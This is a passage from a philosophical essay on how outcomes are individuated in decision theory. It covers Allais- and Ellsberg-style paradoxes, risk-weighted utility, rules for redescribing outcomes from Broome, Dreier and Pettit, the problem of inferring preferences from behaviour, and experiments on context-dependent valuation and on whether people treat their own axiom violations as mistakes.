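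Baccelli and Mongin are more sympathetic to a redescription of a paradox that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn contains one red ball and two others, each of which is black or yellow. Ellsberg would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No probabilities fit both preferences, because if red is more probable than black, adding the probability of yellow to both can't reverse the order.

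The redescription separates uncertainty about the urn's colours from uncertainty about the draw. Suppose the two unknown balls are equally likely to be black-black, black-yellow, yellow-black or yellow-yellow. A bet's value is the square root of its chance of winning, averaged over these four cases. Red has a 1/3 chance in every case, so it is worth 0.58. Black has chances of 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0, so it is worth 0.49. "Black or yellow" has a 2/3 chance in every case and is worth 0.82, while "red or yellow" has chances of 1/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 1 and is worth 0.80. These values yield Ellsberg's choices with only a slight departure from expected utility, which is why Baccelli and Mongin approve of theories of this form. But the improvement comes from describing the uncertainty better, and the prizes are unchanged.

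### Outcomes that include everything

Schwarz thinks that economists and philosophers mean different things by "utility", and he denies that outcomes are sums of money by default. If an outcome is a complete world, or a proposition that settles everything the agent cares about, it includes everything that matters to her, so writing the situation into its description is neither incomplete nor improvised. He has little interest in the existing theories of regret or politeness because each allows for only one or two extra concerns. If he wanted to predict what consumers do, he says, he would try keeping the expected utility rule and restricting the utility function.

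This is a good answer to the complaint that redescription is unsystematic, but it doesn't justify any particular label. A philosopher who thinks regret explains Allais's choices still has to show that it does.

Schwarz doubts that feelings are the whole explanation. In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, he imagines that the draw happens after the chooser's death, the money goes to her children, and they never learn of the gamble. Nobody would feel regret or frustration, yet a cautious person might make the same choices. He suggests that she cares about taking risks, so B's bad outcome is "nothing, after an avoidable risk". D's bad outcome is different because the alternative, C, was also risky.

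He also discusses an example from the economist Mark Machina. A mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat directly to either child. If the only outcomes are "Abbie gets it" and "Ben gets it", the expected utility of the toss is an average of their two utilities, so it can't be higher than both. If the outcome includes how the child got the treat, a fair toss can be best.

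But this makes her utilities harder to measure. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, which placed Bangkok between Amsterdam and Cardiff, requires a person to compare outcomes with gambles over other outcomes. "Abbie gets the treat without any chance process" can't be the prize in a gamble, because winning it would involve a chance process, and the mother can't sensibly rank an impossible gamble. Schwarz considers this a real drawback, since it removes a popular way of defining utility and a popular argument for maximising its expected value. He thinks other methods may still work, such as Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey's, which replaces gambles with propositions like "a or b".

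### Attitudes to risk in the rule or in the utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak would leave the outcomes alone and change the rule of choice. To a person's utilities and probabilities, Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, adds her attitude to risk, which determines how much weight she gives to the better results of a gamble compared with the worse ones. A risk function r represents this attitude. For outcomes x₁, x₂ and x₃, from worst to best, a gamble is worth

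u(x₁) + r(chance of x₂ or better)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(chance of x₃)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)].

If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of 100 or 0 is worth only 25.

With r(p) = p² and the earlier utilities, B is worth 0.99² × 10 + 0.1² × 3 = 9.831, less than A's 10. C is worth 0.11² × 10 = 0.121, less than D's 0.1² × 13 = 0.13. The person therefore makes Allais's choices, preferring A to B and D to C. C and D have the same values as for the disappointed person, although no outcome now includes disappointment.

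Buchak regards decision theory as an account of how to take means to one's ends. Outcomes are the ends and acts are the means, so utilities should belong only to outcomes. Someone who wants money and dislikes gambling for it may just be cautious in pursuing that one end, rather than having a second end of avoiding risk.

Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that the standard theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory allows. His construction, also set out in the blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), assigns utilities to pairs, each consisting of an outcome and the gamble that led to it. The utility of getting x from a gamble is s·u(x), where

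s = [r(chance of x or better) − r(chance of better than x)] / (chance of x).

For gamble B, s is 0.1 for 500 million francs, 1.09 for 100 million and 1.99 for nothing. The new utilities are therefore 1.3, 10.9 and 0. Their expected value is 0.10 × 1.3 + 0.89 × 10.9 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.831, which equals Buchak's value.

Pettigrew groups outcomes that have equal utility. Buchak had considered a similar construction that treated them separately, and found that its values depended on the order in which they were listed. She accepts that he has solved this problem. The risk function fixes how each outcome's utility changes from one gamble to another, so he can't freely choose a new number for each outcome in each gamble.

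Pettigrew defends the pairs by pointing out that people may care about how an outcome comes about. A person can reasonably think a death is worse if she caused it than if someone else did. She starts from the value of a death she didn't cause and adjusts it for her part in it. In the same way, Pettigrew starts from the value of a certain prize and adjusts it for the risk. He thinks a risk-averse person who wins the top prize values it less than if it had been certain, because she knows she was lucky.

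But the numbers for B are hard to accept as measures of what someone cares about. With them, 100 million francs from B is worth 10.9 and 500 million from B is worth 1.3, as if she would rather win the smaller prize. The ranking also depends on where the original scale has its zero. If we subtract 10 from every original utility, winning nothing is worth −10, 100 million is worth 0 and 500 million is worth 3. Her preferences among gambles stay the same, but the new utilities for B are −19.9, 0 and 0.3, so the larger prize is now better. Buchak makes both points with an example of her own and calls Pettigrew's utility "a muddle" of two attitudes.

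This objection is serious if utility is supposed to represent everything a person cares about, but minor if it only has to fit her choices. The disappointment version, by contrast, leaves the prizes in a sensible order. From B, winning 500 million is worth 13, winning 100 million is worth 10 − 0.2 = 9.8, and winning nothing is worth −10.2. Shifting the zero point doesn't change that order. However, this version can't match every risk function.

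Pettigrew also argues directly for expected utility, treating the value of a gamble as an estimate of the utility it will yield. For example, one bet yields a utility of 100 if a coin lands heads and 0 otherwise, and another yields 100 if it lands tails and 0 otherwise. Each bet is worth 50 by expected utility and 25 by Buchak's rule with r(p) = p². However the coin lands, one bet yields 100 and the other yields 0, so the squared errors sum to 5,000 for the estimates of 50 and 6,250 for the estimates of 25.

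Buchak replies that although these estimates are worse, the person won't necessarily choose an act that turns out worse however the coin lands. The result also depends on squaring the errors, which makes large errors count disproportionately. Without squaring, each set of errors sums to 100.

Buchak's approach still requires someone to decide what the outcomes are. In *Replies to Commentators*, she responds to Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg, who argue that Allais's choices are hard to fit into her theory once we notice that money is a gamble over what it might lead to.

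### When choices no longer reveal beliefs

Richer descriptions can also make it harder to tell what a person believes. Suppose the utility u(s, x) of an outcome x depends on the state s in which it occurs, and let p(s) be the probability she gives to that state. Each state then contributes p(s)u(s, x) to expected utility. For any other probabilities q that are positive in every state,

p(s)u(s, x) = q(s) · [p(s)/q(s)]u(s, x).

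A person with probabilities p and utility u therefore makes the same choices as a person with probabilities q and utility (p/q)u. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane examined this problem in 1990, and the economist Edi Karni has also worked on it.

For example, suppose someone is indifferent between 50 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow. If a dollar is worth the same to her in any weather, she must think the probability of rain is 1/2. But if a dollar is worth three times as much to her on a wet day, perhaps because she needs a taxi, her probability must be 1/4. The ticket is then worth 1/4 × 3 = 0.75, and the 50 cents are worth 0.5 × (1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 1) = 0.75. No other bet on the weather could distinguish the two explanations.

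Savage avoided the problem by assuming that utility doesn't depend on the state. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, count this requirement among the features of his theory that don't fully agree with common sense. The assumption lets us learn which of two events a person thinks more probable by asking which she would rather bet on for the same prize. If we write the situation into the outcome, there may no longer be a common prize, because nobody can award "lemonade in hot weather" on a cold day. Buchak points out that if we describe outcomes as finely as possible and put no other restriction on their utilities, any probabilities will fit a person's choices.

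Bolker and Jeffrey's method doesn't fully solve this. Mongin and Baccelli explain that preferences determine the probabilities in that theory only if utility has no upper or lower limit. The philosopher James Joyce therefore adds a separate ranking of propositions by how probable the person finds them. Mongin and Baccelli note that this departs from the tradition of deriving beliefs from preferences alone. The departure seems minor if one is willing to ask people directly how likely they think something is, such as rain.

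The problem matters to anyone who wants to advise someone betting on rain. If she overestimates the chance of rain, a forecast could correct her estimate, but if she needs money more on wet days, she has made no mistake. The problem doesn't affect predictions of her bets, or the Allais paradox, where the probabilities are given.

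## Which differences between outcomes may count

Writing the situation into the outcomes makes the polite guest's choices fit a utility function, and can do the same for the cautious gambler's. It can also make any other choices fit, because the method doesn't limit which features a description may include. In 1975, after considering regret as an answer to the Allais paradox, Tversky objected that if we may interpret outcomes however we like, the theory "becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints" (quoted in Baccelli and Mongin). We could then no longer use it to predict what people will do or to criticise what they have done.

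Raiffa raised the same worry in 1968, objecting that after such a redescription, a payoff of zero in one situation no longer counts as the same outcome as a payoff of zero in another. MacCrimmon and Larsson wrote in 1979 that theorists have to balance redefining outcomes against accepting that some choices violate the theory. Philosophers have since proposed several rules for doing this.

### A utility function for any behaviour

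*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) gives the example of Herb, whose only aim is a high return on his investments. But Herb hates buying Fiat shares when the alternative is Volkswagen, hates buying Volkswagen when the alternative is Renault, and likes buying Fiat when the alternative is Renault. So he prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat.

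We can remove the circle in Herb's preferences by splitting Fiat into two outcomes. "Fiat instead of Renault" goes at the top of his ranking, followed by Renault, Volkswagen and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen". Filipović points out that the same split works for any A, B and C that someone prefers in a circle. A broker who charged Herb a fee for each swap could still empty his account, even though his preferences would be transitive.

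If we assign utilities to whole histories, the trick works for any behaviour. If nothing is left to chance, exactly one history will occur, and we can give it a utility of 1 and every other history 0. The agent's actual behaviour is then the only way to get a utility of 1. If chance plays a part, we can instead assign 1 to every history in which the agent acts, at each step, as it actually would given what had happened so far, and 0 to the rest. Its actual behaviour then guarantees a utility of 1, the highest possible. The agent who values getting a mug at +5 and losing it at −2 maximises a utility of this kind by trading until she has no money left.

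This construction is useless for prediction, since we have to know what the agent does before we can write the function down. A function that assigns 0 to every history also fits all behaviour, because every action maximises it. The claim that some utility function fits an agent's behaviour is therefore empty, but a particular utility function can still predict a good deal. Someone who worked out from a few plates how much the polite guest dislikes taking the largest slice could predict his choice from the next plate.

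Likewise, we can't criticise an agent for failing to maximise a function designed to fit everything she does. But if she says she trades in mugs to make money, her trades fail by her own standard. To criticise her, we need evidence of what she wants beyond the choices we are judging.

### Coherence arguments and whole histories

People who work on AI safety have had a similar debate. The forum post *What are we assuming about utility functions?* separates several claims that they tend to conflate, including the claim that AI systems will behave more like utility maximisers as their abilities improve. People usually support this claim with coherence arguments, such as money pumps, which try to show that an agent that violates certain axioms will suffer avoidable losses.

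One commenter replied that every program already behaves as if it were maximising some utility function. He tried three ways of restricting the functions to give the claim some content, and rejected them all:

- The function could have to be simple, but human values are complicated.
- It could have to depend only on the state of the world, but people care about entire histories and would prevent suffering in the past if they could.
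- It could have to be comprehensible to humans, but an AI system that extrapolated the values of an octopus might end up with something very alien.

Money pump arguments are especially hard to apply to an agent whose utility depends on its whole history. Such an agent never returns to where it started, because the trades become part of its history. These arguments work only if we assume that the agent doesn't care about the trades for their own sake.

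Other commenters disagreed about which theorems count as coherence arguments. One excluded von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem because it takes probabilities as given. Someone who breaks the independence axiom might pay to throw a switch and then pay to throw it back, but he thought this was a sure loss only if the stated probabilities were correct. He preferred theorems that derive probabilities from the agent's own choices. Another replied that a few well-tested coins would be enough to infer an agent's other probabilities from its choices. If an agent prefers A to B, and is indifferent between "a 60 percent chance of A, otherwise B" and "A if it rains, otherwise B", it must think the chance of rain is 60 percent.

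This reply doesn't help if outcomes are whole histories. Winning A through the coin and winning A through the rain are then different outcomes, and the agent might prefer one to the other.

Simplicity seems to me the most promising of the three restrictions, as long as it is a matter of degree.

A strict cap on complexity would exclude human values, but we can still expect an agent's aims to be simpler than a full list of its actions. The function that assigns 1 to whatever the agent does is no simpler than such a list, because describing it means describing all the agent's behaviour.

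### Broome's rule

In his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, Broome begins his answer with a man called Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down a mountain to stay home would be cowardly. His preferences form a circle like Herb's, but they make some sense. If we split "home" into "home, without cowardice" and "home, with cowardice", the first goes at the top of his ranking and the second at the bottom.

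Broome wants to allow Maurice's split without allowing Herb's. Under his rule, two outcomes count as different if and only if they differ in a way that could rationally justify preferring one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. If staying at home really is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, it is worse than staying at home when the alternative is Rome, so Maurice has a justifier. The return on Fiat shares is the same whatever Herb turned down, so he seems to have none.

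Broome's second version allows any distinction between outcomes but requires people to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in any justifier. The effect is the same, because if Herb has to be indifferent between the two kinds of Fiat, he can't rank one at the top and the other at the bottom.

In his 2022 book on money pumps, which Schwarz quotes, Johan Gustafsson counts two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between getting one for certain and getting the other for certain. This rule matches Broome's as long as a person must either prefer one outcome or be indifferent. If she may have neither attitude, rationality could forbid a preference without requiring indifference. Broome would then treat the outcomes as the same, and Gustafsson would treat them as different. Gustafsson's rule is also awkward for an outcome such as "Abbie gets the treat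 after a fair coin toss", which nobody can get for certain.

The obvious difficulty is recognising a justifier. Filipović, drawing on the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, changes Maurice's story. Maurice now prefers mountaineering to home because he would spend the evening at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly after refusing to climb one. Feeling silly makes staying at home a different outcome if it makes the evening worse in a way that counts. But to know whether it counts, we first have to know whether Maurice may rationally treat an evening at home with that feeling differently from one without it. If feeling silly is enough to make the outcome different, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred of certain comparisons isn't.

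This is the strongest objection to Broome's rule. It means that the rule can't settle a disputed case, because someone has to decide what is rational before applying it. It doesn't show that the rule is wrong.

### Can a Humean keep the axioms?

Broome turns the need for such decisions into an argument against followers of David Hume. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he defines a Humean as someone who thinks that no preference is irrational in itself, not even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's little finger. Unlike an extreme Humean, a moderate one adds that some preferences can't rationally be held together. For example, if you prefer the result of act A to that of act B, and don't otherwise care which you do, it is irrational to prefer doing B. A moderate Humean also considers circular preferences irrational. Filipović regards axiomatic decision theory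 as a formal version of this moderate view.

Broome argues that a moderate Humean must either allow any pattern of choices, as the extreme Humean does, or stop being a Humean. Without a limit on how outcomes may be described, transitivity rules out no pattern of choices. But imposing a limit means holding that some preferences, such as Herb's preference for one kind of Fiat over the other, are irrational in themselves, and a Humean can't accept that.

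Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, replies that Broome expects decision theory to choose between descriptions of a problem, a task Mamou would leave to a separate theory of representation. Anyone who applies decision theory starts from a description and assumes that it includes everything the agent cares about. If Maurice cares only about where he goes, there are three outcomes and his preferences are irrational. If he also cares about cowardice, there are four and his preferences are fine. He can't claim that both descriptions are right.

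Mamou's other example is an experiment about a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will save 200 to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone. But when the same programmes are described by the number who will die, most people prefer the gamble. Mamou points out that we can call this inconsistent only if we assume that "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" describe the same outcome for the people choosing.

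Mamou is right that transitivity has content once the description is fixed. But Herb can always propose a description that makes him consistent, so the theory of representation will need a rule for rejecting it. Mamou acknowledges that a general argument against Humeans might still succeed at that stage. His reply answers the charge that the axioms are empty, but it does not show that a Humean can say when someone has broken them.

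### Dreier's rule

James Dreier (1996) looked for a limit on which differences count that a Humean could accept. His rule, in Buchak's wording, is that outcomes are different if and only if the agent actually has a preference between them. His reason is that a justification does little to show that an agent is rational if it isn't the agent's own. Someone could have Maurice's circular preferences without ever thinking about cowardice. Under Broome's rule, those preferences might still count as rational because a concern about cowardice would justify them. Dreier thinks such a person has simply made a mistake.

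To find out, Dreier would ask Maurice whether he cares about the relation between mountaineering and the alternative of staying at home. In particular, he would ask whether Maurice prefers "home, when the alternative was Rome" to mountaineering. Maurice could never face this choice, since the alternative to home would then be mountaineering rather than Rome, but he may still have an opinion about it.

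Mamou objects that Dreier's test can give the wrong answer. His example, Mauricette, has the same circular preferences as Maurice. She prefers skiing to staying at home and Rome to skiing, but she prefers home to Rome because she would be homesick in Rome if she knew she could have stayed at home. She fails the test because she doesn't prefer any kind of stay at home to skiing, yet her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's. The objection works against the test but not the rule, because Mauricette does have a preference between a trip to Rome when she could have stayed at home and one when she couldn't.

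To apply the rule in general, though, we would have to ask about every such comparison. If three options are offered in pairs, each option counts as two outcomes, one for each alternative it could be paired with. This makes six outcomes and 15 possible comparisons, but someone could face only three of these as choices. With ten options, there are 90 outcomes and 4,005 comparisons, of which someone could face 45.

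Baccelli and Mongin think asking people works in simple cases, such as the woman who declines tea after an offer of cocaine, but is less useful for the Allais paradox. A person may say she avoided a gamble because she would have regretted losing, but that doesn't tell us which possible outcomes involve regret, or how much. They still consider Dreier's rule the best of those they discuss, and suggest using Broome's when nobody can ask the agent and her reasons are fairly obvious.

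Herb's case is the more serious problem for Dreier's rule. If he sincerely hates owning a Fiat instead of a Volkswagen, he has a preference between the two kinds of Fiat, so the rule lets them count as different outcomes. The rule does exclude circular preferences in people who don't care about the comparison. For instance, people who preferred 7 guilders to 8, 8 to 9, 9 to 10, and 10 to 7 would probably deny that 10 guilders are worth more when the alternative is 7. But anyone with strong enough feelings about comparisons can have circular preferences without violating an axiom.

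### Pettit's rule

Philip Pettit (1991) thinks that people want things for their properties. As Buchak formulates his view, outcomes are different if and only if they differ in properties that the agent wants or wants to avoid. Mamou illustrates the idea with a man who would like to go to the cinema but would disappoint his mother by going. The same evening has a property he wants and one he wants to avoid, and we need to know about both to understand his choice. Pettit concludes that decision theory depends on everyday psychology to determine what the outcomes are.

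Baccelli and Mongin doubt that Pettit's rule is separate from Dreier's. The properties a person wants are her reasons for having the preferences she has, so the two rules should usually lead to the same description. They can differ when two outcomes differ in several properties that balance, leaving the person indifferent. Pettit's rule alone separates such outcomes, but this is harmless because they have equal utility. More importantly, someone may prefer one outcome to another because of a mistake in reasoning, without wanting any property that only one of them has. In that case, only Dreier's rule, as Buchak states it, separates the outcomes.

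Pettit's rule also seems better at explaining what is odd about Herb. If Maurice wants to avoid cowardice, he will presumably avoid it in other situations too, so we can check his explanation against the rest of his life. Herb's dislike of "Fiat instead of Volkswagen" may never matter outside that one comparison. That makes his dislike suspicious, but it doesn't violate the rule, because "chosen instead of Volkswagen" is a property that Herb wants to avoid. Unless we limit which properties count, the charge of emptiness applies again.

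### No limit at all

Schwarz rejects all such limits. He imagines someone who prefers x to y although rationality requires indifference. She chooses x when she can and would pay to get it. If x and y have to count as the same outcome, her utility function assigns them the same value, and paying for x looks like a failure to act on her own desires. Schwarz thinks she does exactly what she should given her desires, and that any fault is in the desires themselves.

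This is a good objection to merging the outcomes, but a weaker one to Broome's second version, which keeps x and y separate and requires indifference between them. That version also locates the fault in her preference. Schwarz and Broome could then agree about what is wrong with her but still disagree about whether decision theory should address it.

The strongest argument against Schwarz's position is Tversky's objection that the theory no longer rules anything out. This is true if utilities merely summarise someone's choices, because some utility function will then always fit, and no one can fail to maximise it. But Schwarz takes utility to represent what a person ultimately cares about. A person can care about one thing and choose another, through confusion or weakness, and the theory then gives us a reason to criticise her, however finely we describe the outcomes.

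Filipović instead gives up redescription. He argues that attempts to limit it leave the axioms either too permissive or unjustified, and proposes that requirements such as transitivity apply only in some domains. Transitivity might then apply to Herb's investments but not to Maurice's holidays. This keeps the axioms strong where they apply, but someone has to decide which domains those are, and distinguishing Herb's case from Maurice's by domain may be as hard as it was by outcome.

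### Mugs and payments under each rule

The rules give different results for the situation-dependent valuations described earlier. To compare them, take three people:

- A mug owner wants $7 for her mug, though she would have paid only $3 for it, because she dislikes losing things.
- A student wants $9 for a mug she earned and $6 for an identical one that someone handed her, because she is proud of having earned the first.
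- An investor wants only money and pools all she receives, but she prefers two payments of $50 to one of $100 because she takes the square root of each payment and adds the results.

| Rule | Mug about to be lost, mug about to be gained | Earned mug, handed mug | $100 at once, two payments of $50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broome and Gustafsson | Different only if it is rational to mind the loss | Different if it is rational to value the achievement | Same |
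| Dreier | Different only if she has a preference when asked | Different | Different |
| Pettit | Different | Different | Same |
| No limit | May be different | May be different | May be different |

The rules differ least in the student's case. Pride in an achievement is an ordinary reason to value a memento of it, and she can show her preference by selling the mug she was given if she owns both and someone offers $7 for either. Broome's rule could still exclude the distinction if the achievement were too trivial to matter, as a 15-minute quiz might be.

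The mug owner's preference is harder to establish. Nobody can offer her a choice between keeping a mug she owns and gaining one she doesn't own, so under Dreier's rule we have to rely on what she says. She may well say she has no preference between the two. Dreier's rule then treats the outcomes as the same, and her prices can't both come from one ranking of outcomes, even though she dislikes losing things. Pettit's rule separates the outcomes because only one of them spares her a loss. For Broome, whether the outcomes differ depends on whether minding the loss of a mug is more like minding cowardice or more like feeling silly.

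Her reason for asking $7 also matters. Suppose she doesn't mind losing things, but owning the mug has made her like it more, as Shu's experiment suggested. In *A cause of preference is not an object of preference* (1993), Broome criticises economists for treating what causes a preference as part of what the person prefers. It would be the same mistake to treat "a mug I own" as a further thing she wants, because owning the mug only explains why she wants it more. She would have one set of preferences before she got the mug and another afterwards. A function of possessions and ownership could record both sets, but if it gave a mug 3 for a non-owner and 7 for an owner, the difference of 4 wouldn't represent any preference of hers.

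The rules conflict most clearly over the investor. Two payments have no feature she wants that one payment lacks, so under Pettit's rule there is only one outcome, $100, and she can't consistently prefer it to itself. Broome's rule gives the same result, because splitting the money doesn't make her any better off. Both rules would separate the outcomes if she couldn't save, or if she enjoyed each payment as a separate event. Under Dreier's rule, her preference is enough to make the outcomes different. His question to Maurice suggests a stricter reading, on which she would also have to care about the number of payments. On that reading, Dreier would agree with Pettit.

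The conflict affects how we judge the investor if she accepts the trader's offer of ten payments of $10 together with a bill for $101, which loses her a dollar. Under Pettit's rule or Broome's, she has made a mistake. If we set no limit and read her utilities off her choices, she has paid a dollar for a series of payments that she preferred. Schwarz's position also lets us distinguish the ten payments from a single payment of $100, but we don't have to conclude that she preferred them. Since money is all she ultimately cares about, the two have the same utility for her, and she shouldn't have taken the deal.

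## Part of what people value, or a mistake in valuing

Every rule for separating outcomes depends on what a person cares about or ought to care about, and the mug owner's prices don't show either. Perhaps she minds losing things, in which case the loss belongs in her utility function. Or perhaps a mug is worth $3 to her throughout, and once she owns one she overestimates how much she would miss it. The second account keeps her utility fixed and treats the $7 price as a mistake in applying it.

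Both accounts predict the same prices, but the difference matters to anyone who acts on her behalf. Suppose a friend sells her mug for $5 while she is away. On the first account, she has lost something worth $7 to her and is $2 worse off. On the second, she is $2 better off, even if she complains.

### Why behaviour alone can't decide

Watching her for longer won't help, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an explanation of someone's behaviour into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which includes her biases and turns her wants into actions. An explanation fits if p(R) = π, where π is the policy she follows.

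Any reward function R fits any behaviour, because we can pair R with a planner that produces a person's policy π no matter which reward function it receives. Further observation can't narrow down R, since π already contains everything she would ever do. What she says about her motives can't narrow it down either, because speaking is part of her behaviour.

The usual response to too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Simplicity seemed a promising limit on utility functions when the only question was which function an agent maximises, but it does much less when the planner is unknown too. Three absurd explanations turn out to be about as simple as any explanation of her behaviour can be:

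- She wants nothing, so R is always 0, and her planner produces her actual behaviour regardless.
- R is 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- R is −1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Adding one short instruction ("apply p to R") to a program for any explanation that fits gives a program for π, so the shortest program for π is at most slightly longer than the one for the simplest explanation. A few more short instructions turn π into any of the three absurd explanations, so none of them can be much more complex than the simplest explanation.

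We can't even tell a want from its opposite by choosing the simplest explanation. Suppose a liking for mugs and a sensible planner explain what someone does. A dislike of mugs and a planner that pursues the reverse of what she wants explain it equally well, and describing them takes only one more instruction.

The proof has a gap, because the length of an instruction depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which a sensible explanation had the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones. Their example is a study in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A sensible explanation has to include the size of this bias for each person and product, and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

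People nevertheless judge each other's mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, which the paper calls normative assumptions. Even the modest assumptions that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, and sometimes fail, rule out all three absurd explanations. But these assumptions don't help with the mug example, because a person who minds losses and a person who misjudges them are both quite ordinary.

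Stronger assumptions can be wrong, and then a program that relies on them learns the wrong values. In Marklund and colleagues' 2026 example, the program treated means as ends because it relied on the assumption that people choose only by the rewards along the way.

Evidence about how someone reaches a decision can sometimes show what she wants when her behaviour doesn't. In another example from the paper, Alice has a strong poker hand, but Bob is betting as though his is stronger. She calls. She may want money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob and expect to lose because he seems confident. The two reward functions are exact opposites. If we could see that she had estimated her chances from the cards and called because they were above one half, we would conclude that she wanted the money. This works only if we know that the quantity in her head is an estimate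 of her chances of winning, which is easier to establish for a labelled computer program than for a brain.

### Learning which option is better than its neighbour

A series of learning experiments comes close to showing that people make a mistake in valuing. In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018) had 60 people choose between abstract symbols that could win or lose them money. The symbols came in fixed pairs. In each pair, the better symbol gave the good result 75 percent of the time and the worse one 25 percent.

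| Pair | Average result of better symbol | Average result of worse symbol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain €1 or nothing | +75 cents | +25 cents |
| Gain 10 cents or nothing | +7.5 cents | +2.5 cents |
| Lose 10 cents or nothing | −2.5 cents | −7.5 cents |
| Lose €1 or nothing | −25 cents | −75 cents |

After the learning stage, the experimenters mixed the pairs and asked people which of two symbols had the higher value, without telling them the results of their choices. Across all pairings, people chose the better 10-cent symbol 71 percent of the time it appeared and the worse €1 symbol only 41 percent of the time, although the €1 symbol pays more than three times as much on average. They also chose the better symbol from the small-loss pair more often than the worse one from the small-gain pair, so they tended to prefer a symbol that loses money on average to one that gains it. Both reversals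 also appeared when people chose directly between the two symbols.

The best-fitting model mixes two records of each result. One is the amount of money. The other is 1 for the good result of the pair and 0 for the bad one, whether the good result is winning €1 or not losing 10 cents. If both records have equal weight and we count money in euros, the better 10-cent symbol has a learned value of ½ × 0.75 + ½ × 0.075 = 0.41, and the worse €1 symbol has ½ × 0.25 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.25. The reversal appears once the weight of the relative record exceeds about 26 percent.

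Recording results in this way has advantages. People learned to avoid losses as well as they learned to obtain gains, even though the best possible result with a loss pair was to lose nothing. Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri studied the trade-off further in 2021. Their laboratory, LNC2, explains that treating results as wins or losses helps people make better decisions more quickly, and that because the brain doesn't know what the next task will be, this benefit can make up for occasional bad choices when an old option appears in a new setting.

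More general versions of the rule score each result by where it falls between the worst and the best in its context. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* describes a version in which only these two extremes matter, however many options there are. Under that rule, 20 cents counts as 1 if the range is 0 to 20 cents, and as 0.5 if it is 0 to 40 cents.

*Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (2023) proposes that people may value reaching a goal, such as getting the better result of a pair, as well as the money. This would explain their choices without assuming that they wanted only money and misremembered which symbols paid it. The model explained three earlier data sets, with 935 participants in total, about as well as models in which people rescale the money. One group of 75 people again preferred options with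 a small average loss to options with a small average gain, choosing the more profitable option only 40 percent of the time. Both kinds of model reproduced this preference.

When each result is either the good or the bad one of its pair, the two explanations can produce identical numbers. The 1 for a good result is a distorted record of money under one explanation and a real reward under the other, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem arises in a laboratory task with only eight symbols.

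The final choices still look like mistakes to me on either explanation. Someone may well have enjoyed beating the other symbol during the learning stage, which would help explain how the habit formed. But that enjoyment is a weaker reason to keep the habit in the mixed pairs, where the other symbol was gone, the task was to pick the symbol with the higher value, and nobody learned whether they had succeeded.

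### Asking people about their own mistakes

Another approach is to show people which axiom they have broken and see what they do. Savage did this to himself, reversed one of his preferences on reflection, and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, turned this into an experiment with 110 people, mostly students. They count a violation as a mistake if the person would not have made it had she known she was breaking the axiom. In the first part, participants saw rules illustrated with coloured circles and decided whether to have each rule applied for them or make the relevant choice themselves. Six of the rules were axioms, including transitivity, independence, and the contraction condition that the polite guest broke. Six others were their opposites, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, you get C rather than A". About 85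 percent of participants wanted a typical axiom applied, compared with only about 10 percent for a typical opposite.

In the second part, participants chose between gambles that the experimenters had picked to provoke violations of the axioms. People who had selected an axiom did not follow it more often. They broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who hadn't selected it, a difference that could be due to chance.

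In the third part, participants saw each rule they had selected next to the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, give up the rule, do both, or change nothing. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 percent of cases, gave up the rule in 13 percent, and left the conflict unresolved in 37 percent. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47 percent as mistakes by the participants' own standards, but warn against generalising this to all violations.

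Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one axiom at a time. People might change their choices just because someone has pointed out a conflict, so the reanalysis compared each axiom with its opposite, which a few participants had also selected and broken. Transitivity and the contraction condition were the only axioms for which people were clearly more willing to change their choices to fit the axiom than to fit its opposite. For independence, the axiom violated in the Allais paradox, there was no clear difference. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment on independence, people changed 31 percent of conflicting choices to fit the axiom and 31 percent to fit its opposite.

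The absence of a clear difference in the laboratory is weak evidence, because few people there had selected the opposite rules. The online result is stronger evidence. Bayle and colleagues also ran a new experiment on the contraction condition with 451 people, which confirmed the original findings for that axiom, though the effects were smaller. They suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of more complicated axioms even when someone points them out.

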